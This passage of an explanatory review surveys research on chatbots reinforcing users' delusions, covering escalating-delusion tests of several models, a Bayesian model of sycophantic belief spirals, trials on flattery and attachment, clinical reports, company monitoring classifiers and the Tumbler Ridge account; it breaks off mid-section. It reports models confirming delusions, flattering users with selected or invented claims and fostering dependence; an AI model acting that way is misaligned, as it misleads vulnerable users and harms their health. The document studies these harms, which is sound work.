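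Luke Nicholls, quoted by PC Gamer, called the reinforcement of delusions "a preventable alignment failure". The results support him, since all five models were tested on a long conversation and some did much better than others. But the study used only one simulated conversation, so a different delusion might produce a different ranking.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, tested more models with a simulated user whose mental state declines more slowly. They wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated man who sleeps badly and grows suspicious of technology, including the chatbot itself. In late 2025 they sent these messages, one per day and in the same order, to 15 models. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated his experiences as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded when a model told him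 to stop or limit his use of chatbots.

| Model | First day it raised a mental health problem | Day it began to do so consistently | First day it advised less chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | Never |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | Never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | Never | 29 |
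| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never |

The researchers describe four trajectories. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the user as ill very early and referred him elsewhere, which they consider premature. The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but presented themselves as the ones to help with it. A middle group, including GPT-4o, recognised the problem only in the last ten days. The remaining four models never did, and helped build the delusion. The paper's summary of the four groups omits Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, though both recognised the problem within a week and usually advised the user to step away.

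As the month went on, the models that never recognised the problem gave the user fewer explanations of the subjects he raised and more emotional support. This may be the most dangerous combination for someone like Stein-Erik Soelberg, because the chatbot becomes warmer as the user gets worse but never questions what he believes.

Recognising the danger too early can also do harm. A man who mentions one odd coincidence on day 3 may only be tired, and a chatbot that tells him to seek treatment and leave could embarrass him or lead him to switch to a more agreeable one. An ideal model might ask about his sleep on day 3 and become more direct as the evidence builds. The researchers had no real user to observe, so the study can't show which approach would have helped most.

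It also can't separate the effect of length from that of severity, because the messages usually became more alarming as the conversation went on. Claude Opus 4.1 changed its approach abruptly on day 21, which suggests that something in that day's message prompted the change. Sending that message to a fresh copy of the model would show whether the change depended on the first 20 days. Each model also went through the script only once, so nobody knows whether it would react on the same day in a second run.

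### The chat product and the programming interface

Most automated tests reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which software developers use. Ordinary users type into a website or an app, where the company may add a system prompt, filters or a way of switching between models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API with the chat product for ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. In 56 conversations of 20 turns each, another model played a user drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or signs of a hidden reality. Research assistants copied the messages into the chat product by hand and graded the replies.

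ChatGPT-4o produced nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the product. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the product, though the difference was smaller. Researchers therefore can't correct API results by assuming that the product is always safer. DelusionEval used the API, so its percentages may not match what people saw in their apps.

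In the chat product, the two models referred users to help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, which resembles OpenAI's account of safeguards that work at first and weaken later. ChatGPT-5 made few referrals at first and more as the conversation continued. Counting only the total would have missed this difference, which could matter a lot to someone whose crisis comes late in a long conversation.

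The result also depended on when the model was tested. Through the API, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. The model's API name stayed the same but referred to whichever version OpenAI was offering at the time. DelusionEval reduced this problem for some models by specifying dated versions.

Kirgis and colleagues tested conversations of 20 turns, which is short compared with the longest ones in the logs, and used temporary chats, so memory played no part. Their two human graders agreed only moderately. In one conversation, the simulated user claimed to be in an ambulance and then at a hospital while still typing, and ChatGPT-5 responded approvingly. A grader might count that as a successful referral, although the chatbot had no way of knowing whether anyone had called for help.

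### Length and content

Some failures, such as the Bing chatbot's threat to Marvin von Hagen, need almost no conversation history. Long histories seem to do the most harm when they contain a story that the model can continue, such as a love affair with the user or a secret discovery. They are most useful when the danger is spread over many messages, as it was in Sewell Setzer's chats. The same history can help or harm, depending on whether the model treats it as evidence about the user or as a plot to continue. Training appears to make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem in the 30-day script, while Sonnet 4.5 recognised it on day 6.

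To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to send the same final message after a long harmless conversation, a short delusional one and a long delusional one. Lu and colleagues came closest when they compared coding and therapy conversations, but they measured the model's persona, not its answer to a person in crisis. Without this three-way comparison, it is hard to know how much shortening or clearing the context would help. It would remove the chatbot's earlier endorsements, but also the messages that show a user is getting worse.

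## How an agreeable chatbot can change what a user believes

The experiments on conversation length tested chatbots' replies but did not measure how those replies affected real users. In theory, a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a user who reasons carefully, if she mistakes its praise for an independent opinion.

### Ten supportive replies

An invented example shows the arithmetic. A user gives her new theory a 10% chance of being true and describes it to a chatbot, which replies that it is promising. She assumes that such a reply is one and a half times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Statisticians call this figure of 1.5 the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule shows how it should change her belief:

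new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. One supportive reply multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises them to 0.17, a chance of 14%. Ten supportive replies multiply the original odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which gives odds of 6.4 and a chance of about 87%.

No single reply moved her far, and her arithmetic is correct, but she used the wrong ratio. If training has made the chatbot praise nearly every theory, it is about as likely to praise a false one as a true one. The ratio is then close to 1, so after ten replies she should still be at about 10%.

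### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra and colleagues built a model in which the chatbot's reply depends on the opinion the user has just expressed. In their example, she wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and thinks each equally likely. In the model, vaccines are in fact safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her beliefs. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she expresses that view 60% of the time.
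2. The chatbot receives two news items. Each points towards safety with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. The chatbot reports one item. Under the impartial rule, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully. Under the sycophantic rule, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if that means inventing it. The chance that it follows the sycophantic rule is π.
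4. The user updates her belief in each possible answer, H:

new belief in H ∝ P(reply | H) × old belief in H

P(reply | H) is the chance of that reply if H is true, and ∝ means she rescales the results for the two answers so that they add up to 100%. She assumes the chatbot is always impartial, so she expects a report of danger with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, as in the invented example.

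Suppose she begins by mentioning doubts about the flu vaccine. One of that day's two headlines is about a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other is about a child who had a severe allergic reaction. Under the sycophantic rule, the chatbot mentions the allergic reaction or invents a link to autism. Her belief that vaccines are dangerous rises from 50% to 60%, so she is more likely to voice the same doubt in the next round and get more support for it. She reaches 99%, the threshold for a catastrophic spiral, once the replies pointing to danger outnumber those pointing to safety by 12.

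The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot (π = 0). They were significantly more common even when π was 0.1, and occurred in half of the conversations when π was 1. In the other half, the user became sure of the truth, but only because the chatbot had repeated her own leanings back to her.

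False information alone does not explain this result. When the researchers replaced the flattering chatbot with one that invented claims at random, some users still spiralled, but fewer did at every level of π above zero. Random falsehoods don't follow the user's opinion, so they tend to cancel out.

### Truthful flattery and informed users

A company might respond by making its chatbot cite only real evidence. In this version of the model, the chatbot reports whichever true item best suits the user's opinion. Even though vaccines are safe, at least one of the two items will point to danger in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²), so a user who voices a fear will usually get a true story that supports it. A user who says vaccines are safe gets support more often, in 84% of rounds. This probably explains why the truthful chatbot caused fewer spirals than the one that could invent claims.

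Warning users is another option. The informed user in the model knows that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often (π). She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then estimates it from the replies while also working out whether vaccines are safe.

| What the chatbot may report | What the user assumes | Values of π at which catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot |
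|---|---|---|
| True or invented items | It is always impartial | 0.1 and above |
| Only true items | It is always impartial | 0.1 and above |
| True or invented items | It may flatter her | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Only true items | It may flatter her | 0.2 and above |

Both measures lowered the rate of spirals, but neither eliminated the risk. When the chatbot flattered constantly, an informed user soon noticed and stopped relying on it, and her belief stayed near 50%. Occasional flattery was more dangerous because enough replies were informative that she kept learning from them. Among informed users, a chatbot that flattered with selected truths caused more spirals than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to recognise as flattery. They point out that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to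 spiral.

The researchers describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but this is true only of people who depend on the chatbot as much as she does. She has no friends or library to consult and cannot decide to ignore the replies. A stubborn person who gave a chatbot's opinion no weight would reason worse in general but be safer here. A starting belief of 50% is also high for many of the ideas in the reported cases, such as that an amateur's theory can break encryption. In the model, a user who starts out leaning towards the truth spirals less often, though sycophancy still raises the rate.

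### Feedback, isolation and lost sleep

In the model, the chatbot's tendency to flatter stays fixed. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) propose that the user and the chatbot both change. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot adapts to it and restates it in fluent, confident prose. People tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, so the user takes the reply as outside confirmation and writes back with more conviction. The chatbot adapts again, and its next reply goes further. The researchers call this bidirectional belief amplification.

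Researchers tested this idea with three copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a worker whose team had not invited him to lunch, another played the chatbot, and the third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the worker's initial paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Across 300 conversations of ten turns, each additional point of paranoia in a chatbot message predicted a rise of 0.37 points in the worker's next message, and each additional point in a worker's message predicted a rise of 0.45 points in the chatbot's next message.

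This shows that the loop can occur in text. It is weak evidence about people, because a language model imitating a worried man may be easier to sway than a real one, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Mehta and colleagues later found that users and chatbots influenced each other in logs of real conversations. Dohnány and colleagues, three of whom work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, call many parts of their proposal speculative.

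The title refers to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that in the classic description, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a non-psychotic companion, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. This is a good objection to the name but not to the mechanism, because a loop requires only that each side's messages influence the other's. Dohnány and colleagues also treat the chatbot's "beliefs" as a role it plays.

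Isolation could strengthen the loop by removing other evidence. In the invented example, a friend's doubts might have a likelihood ratio of two thirds, enough to cancel one supportive reply. A user who stops seeing friends loses that correction and becomes more like the user in Chandra and colleagues' model, who hears only from the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people are especially at risk, because a chatbot offers company without the chance of rejection. Loneliness may also lead people to use chatbots more, so loneliness and chatbot use can reinforce each other.

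Lost sleep could affect the user directly, rather than the evidence they see. It can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, and mania reduces sleep, which leaves more hours for chatting. Au Yeung and colleagues also cite the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard's proposal that mood can spread between user and chatbot, which may help to start or prolong mania. Support for a role of sleep comes mainly from individual cases such as Brooks's, where poor sleep, cannabis and long hours of chatting occurred together.

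### What one conversation can change

Delusions are too dangerous to induce in an experiment, so researchers have tested milder beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery makes people surer that they were right in a quarrel. In two experiments, 1,605 people in the United States imagined themselves in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. The chatbot either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done.

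On a seven-point scale, people who received the flattering reply rated themselves more in the right by 2.07 and 1.55 points in the imagined disputes and by 1.03 points in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. The smaller effects in real disputes fit the Bayesian account, since people know far more about their own disputes than about one they have just read about, so a chatbot's opinion should move them less. However, the experiments also differed in other ways that may explain the smaller effects.

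A warm, human-like tone did not change either judgement. Neither did attributing the reply to an AI rather than a person, although participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. A label that identifies the writer as an AI may therefore give little protection. Such a label also gives users less information than the specific warning about flattery in Chandra and colleagues' model. The flattery had more effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. That matches a study cited by Dohnány and colleagues, in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

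These experiments compared praise with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from criticism that made people less sure of themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, but the result suggests that criticism accounted for part of their effect. However, Cheng and colleagues also found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would make a neutral chatbot harder to distinguish from a flattering one.

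### Weeks of agreement

If supportive replies add up as they do in the arithmetic, users should grow more certain over time. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. The sycophantic group's certainty about their views did not rise over the three weeks and was no higher than the neutral group's. The two groups' intellectual humility was also practically the same (d = 0.01, where d is the difference between group averages in standard deviations and 0.2 counts as small).

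This counts against a general build-up of certainty, but any one belief had little chance to strengthen during the trial. Participants could choose from 16 topics, and the researchers reset the chatbot's history after each conversation. Brooks, by contrast, discussed one theory for three weeks, and the chatbot could build on what it had already written.

The trial did find changes in how participants viewed other people. The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They still preferred to take advice from friends and family, but by a smaller margin than the neutral group (a difference of 0.37 points, d = 0.19). Three weeks of agreement had little effect on how much time they spent with others (d = −0.03).

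In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make someone close to them understand (d = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). The second effect could matter for someone with a strange theory, because a friend might be the first person to question it. When the researchers let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

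### Dose and attachment

Chatbots can also encourage attachment without agreeing with everything a user writes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a Llama model encouraged attachment by adding or subtracting a pattern in its activations, much as Lu and colleagues used the assistant axis. The five settings ranged from cold and formal to very warm, where the chatbot claimed to have emotions and life experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one setting, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without access to their earlier chats. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

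The warmer settings raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points out of 100 and the desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points, compared with the colder settings. Attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting and fell at the warmest, where participants also liked the chatbot less. In the first session, participants found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had narrowed to 4 points by the twentieth.

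About 23% of participants grew more attached to the chatbot, becoming sadder at partings, while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the warm conversations were also about emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11. The researchers call the pattern a sign of dependency, but they inferred it from trends in ratings and did not diagnose anyone.

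The belief that AI systems really are conscious is common in the cases. After four weeks, the warmer settings had raised this belief by 4.9 points out of 100. After a single conversation, the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Most participants still did not believe that AI systems are conscious, and none of this amounts to a delusion, but it is experimental evidence that repeated contact can shift a belief that a single conversation leaves almost unchanged. Access to earlier chats had little effect on most outcomes, though it made AI seem more conscious by 4.5 points.

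### Loneliness and wellbeing

Kirk and colleagues found that warmth had no effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04) after four weeks. Warmer chatbots improved mood straight after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The emotional group probably missed a benefit rather than suffered harm, because they ended up about as well as people who had only one conversation, while the political group did slightly better. The comparison with people who had one conversation is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

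*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. On average they became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but no group went without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain both results.

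The differences between groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, users of the two voices scored 0.03 to 0.04 points lower than text users on a four-point loneliness scale, and 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence on the chatbot. Compared with freely chosen topics, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 points but lowered dependence by 0.06. A more human-like chatbot or a more intimate subject therefore did not consistently make people worse off.

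Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more by the end of the trial, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to chat, so growing loneliness may have led them to use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later, and links sustained companionship with chatbots to less human contact and lower wellbeing. A survey over a year is more realistic than a trial of a few weeks, but it also can't rule out that people turned to companions because their social lives were already getting worse.

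Participants in these trials used chatbots far less than people in the worst cases did. The average participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial chatted for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for under 28, while Brooks averaged more than 14 hours. The trials were also too small to detect a rare harm. At OpenAI's estimated rate for possible signs of psychosis or mania, only one or two of Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants would show them in a given week. An average effect of zero on wellbeing is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people.

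### Reports from clinics

Psychiatrists see some of the people trials miss. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2025 case report by Joseph Pierre and colleagues, "You're Not Crazy", which describes a patient with new-onset psychosis associated with AI use. The title is very close to what ChatGPT told Brooks and Stein-Erik Soelberg. If the illness was new, it is harder to argue that chatbots only affect people who are already psychotic. But psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and many people of that age now use chatbots. A single case can't show whether this patient would have become ill anyway.

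Olsen and colleagues searched the records of a large psychiatric service and found 38 people whose notes pointed to possible harm from chatbots. All 38 were already patients, so the findings are better evidence about whether chatbots worsen an illness than about whether they cause one in a healthy person. According to Au Yeung and colleagues, the records suggest that chatbots may also have worsened existing conditions other than psychosis, including eating disorders. *Technological folie à deux* reports similar patterns among people with emerging psychosis or mania at the British clinics of two psychiatrists who co-wrote it, but gives no count.

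### Cause, aggravation or subject matter

Researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it, or only supply the subject of a person's delusions. Showing that a chatbot caused someone's psychosis would require knowing that the person would otherwise have stayed well. The new-onset case and Brooks's lack of psychiatric history make that possible, but neither establishes it. Cheng and colleagues argue that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, because its effects held across personality and demographic groups. But their evidence is about people becoming surer that they were right in a quarrel, and most people who do so do not become psychotic.

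The evidence for worsening is better, since worsening requires only that a chatbot strengthen an existing belief or mood. Many replies in the logs affirmed such beliefs, and Soelberg's history fits this explanation. A social media study that Au Yeung and colleagues cite found that the link between frequent use and conspiracy beliefs depended on how inclined people already were to see conspiracies. If chatbots work in the same way, they could have a large effect on a few users while having little effect on most.

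The illness may also come first and drive the chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode may write thousands of messages at night, and the log will show grand ideas growing as the conversation gets longer, even if the chatbot added nothing. In that case, the chatbot supplies only the subject of the delusion. This explanation works less well when the chatbot introduced new claims, such as the "surveillance asset" in Soelberg's chats, but a person who was already psychotic might have found another threat anyway.

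Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom often stop the drug and watch whether the symptom goes away. Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to ask how a patient responded to time away from the chatbot, and the answer could provide similar evidence. A hospital stay is a poor test because the patient may also receive medication, regular sleep and company. A better study would follow heavy users, starting before any symptoms appear, and record their health, sleep, social contact and chats.

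It would also have to include proper diagnoses. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* points out that nobody knows what most people in the published cases were suffering from. Brooks's therapist did not think he was psychotic, so in his case the question may be how a chatbot convinced a healthy man of something false.

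## Monitoring: what companies detect and whether models act on it

Companies that run chatbots can look for rare harms that trials miss, because they can search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. They use classifiers to search more text than people could read, and then have to decide what to do about the conversations and users the classifiers flag.

### Messages, conversations and users

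A message-level classifier scores one message at a time, sometimes with a few earlier messages as context. If the score passes a threshold, the company's system may block a reply, show a crisis line number or send the conversation to a reviewer. A conversation-level classifier scores the whole conversation. User-level monitoring combines results from a person's separate conversations over weeks or months.

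Suppose a man complains to a chatbot about noisy neighbours. A few days later he writes that the noise starts whenever he comes home, then that they must know his timetable, and finally that somebody is paying them. A message-level classifier might score the last message 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, below a threshold of 0.8, because many people quarrel with their neighbours and some really are harassed. It would then pass all four messages. Someone who read the whole conversation could see the suspicion growing, and whether the chatbot had encouraged it. But if the man had opened a new chat for each message, a conversation-level classifier would miss the change too.

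Message-level classifiers are still useful because they cost little to run and can act before the chatbot replies, for example to a direct question about suicide like the one Mathias Habib allegedly asked. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that its safeguards worked "primarily at the individual exchange level" and might miss patterns that develop over time. It suggested studying users across conversations, which would mean linking and analysing much more of their private information.

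### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The most widely quoted company figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure The Decoder used.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
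| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some press accounts misprint the first figure as 0.7%, which would be 5.6 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions, because the share of users covers only explicit indicators while the share of messages includes implicit ones.

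OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review them, and used the guides to estimate how common the signs were. It warned that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. Its announcement did not give the classifiers' precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) or recall (the share of unsafe conversations that they catch). Because the signs are rare, even small errors could distort the estimates. If OpenAI's system wrongly counted 3 users in every 10,000 as psychotic or manic, those users would account for almost half of the 0.07% estimate. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

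The definition also affects who is counted. OpenAI's guide to mental health conversations includes isolated delusions as a less severe signal, but the 0.07% figure covers only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The figure might therefore not include someone like Allan Brooks, who may not have been psychotic.

A single message may reveal little, judging by the message figures. If users who showed signs of psychosis or mania wrote as many messages as everyone else, only about one in seven of their messages would show those signs, and the share would be smaller if they wrote more than average.

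### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

OpenAI counted users who seemed unwell or unusually attached to ChatGPT. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether conversations with Claude could leave users "disempowered", meaning that they might come to believe something false, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

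Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" in each category. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from automated summaries of groups of similar conversations.

| Potential for | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
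| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic's rate for severely distorted beliefs, 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania only by coincidence, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI counted people with symptoms, while Anthropic counted conversations based on what the chatbot did, which can include inventing information for someone who is well.

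The researchers also looked for circumstances that might make users easier to influence. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and 1 in 1,200 showed severe attachment to Claude. Potential disempowerment was generally more common when these circumstances were more severe. Moderate or severe potential disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

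More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a "severe" rating for a moderate conversation counts as agreement. Moderate cases of distorted beliefs were about five times as common as severe ones. If Opus had rated just 5% of the moderate cases one level too high, those cases would make up about a quarter of the ones it called severe.

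The study supports monitoring whole conversations, especially for delusions. Most conversations that could distort a user's beliefs got worse as they went on. Users brought a suspicion or a claim to a special identity, Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built on the reply. Some asked whether they were crazy, as Stein-Erik Soelberg did. Potential distortion of values or actions more often stayed at the same level. But Opus judged these trends from summaries of groups, so they are broad patterns rather than exact frequencies.

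In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had confronted people or ended relationships because of it. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted sending them. These figures are probably too low, because the researchers could recognise such a case only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation.

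Low user ratings would be a poor way for a company to find deluded users, who may rate a conversation highly because they think the chatbot has helped them discover the truth. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, but not when they had adopted a false belief.

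The share of these rated conversations with potential disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed, whether users had become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or whether different people were giving feedback.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 70 of every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is OpenAI's estimated rate. A hypothetical classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

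correct flags = 70 × 0.90 = 63

wrong flags = 99,930 × 0.01 ≈ 999

share of flags that are correct = 63 / (63 + 999) ≈ 6%

The classifier is unlikely to flag any given healthy user, but there are so many healthy users that wrong flags outnumber correct ones by about 16 to 1. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

Among 800 million users, this classifier would flag about 8.5 million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need nearly 18,000 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people who showed no signs of psychosis or mania.

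A stricter threshold would leave fewer false alarms to review. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of healthy users and still caught 90% of those who need help, 39% of its flags would be correct. In practice, a stricter threshold usually misses more people who need help. A company could also wait for repeated flags, as Steven Adler proposed. If the errors were independent, about 85% of users flagged in two separate weeks would be flagged correctly. But the errors are not independent, because a novelist writing about spies may trigger the same false alarm every week.

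The number of wrong flags a company can tolerate depends on how it responds to a flag. It does little harm to show a crisis line to 16 people who don't need it in order to reach one who does, but sending the police to 16 wrong addresses could do serious harm. A low threshold therefore makes sense for changing the chatbot's reply, but calling the police requires much stronger evidence.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

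On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system detected the account and that staff then reviewed whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, writes that the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it to the police, because it had found no "credible and imminent planning". 1News (2026) reported that OpenAI's threshold for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

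OpenAI has confirmed that its staff considered a referral, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the law firm that represents Adam Raine's parents, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but that OpenAI's leadership declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

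These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a risk can be credible without being imminent. Van Rootselaar may not yet have been planning the attack in June, in which case no reviewer could have found an imminent plan. Requiring imminence suits emergency calls, but it excludes people who may become dangerous over several months.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that OpenAI later discovered a second account. Unless a company can link a new account to the old one, the new account starts without the history of flags that user-level monitoring depends on.

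The police might have found grounds to intervene in June, or they might have spoken to her and left. It is also unclear how selective a referral threshold that included her account would have been. The public knows about the account only because of the attack that followed, and judging the threshold would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

OpenAI has since changed its position. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* quotes a company letter stating that OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police. Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police. A lower threshold for referral might prevent an attack, but it would also bring police to more people who were only writing fiction or expressing anger. Such encounters can be dangerous, especially when the person is deluded, and the distressed man whom Adler mentions died in one.

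OpenAI also cited the user's privacy as a reason for not calling the police. The province objects that the company already had the user's name, email address and IP addresses. Tom's Hardware adds that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed, but did not require, the company to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The objection is strong in this case because human reviewers had read the chats and some reportedly saw a danger, but it would be a much weaker argument for automatically reporting everyone a classifier flags.

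### Giving the risk score to the model

A flag can also change the chatbot's next reply without anyone having to read the conversation. According to the family's lawyers, the 377 flags on Adam Raine's messages led to no effective action. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model receives a classifier's score with each message.

Their classifier produces a DelusionScore, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how likely a message is to contain delusion-related language. They trained it on Reddit posts, half from forums on subjects such as paranoia, hearing voices and feelings of unreality, and half from forums on subjects such as cooking and engineering. On posts not used in training, its precision was 94% and its recall 88%.

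The researchers then had a language model imitate real Reddit users, based on five of each person's posts. These simulated users talked with three chatbots for 34 turns. One group imitated people who had posted at least 100 times in the forums on unusual experiences, and a comparison group imitated people who did not post about mental health. In a third set of conversations, the first group talked with chatbots that received the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and an instruction to respond "accordingly". The table shows the average change in the simulated user's score per turn.

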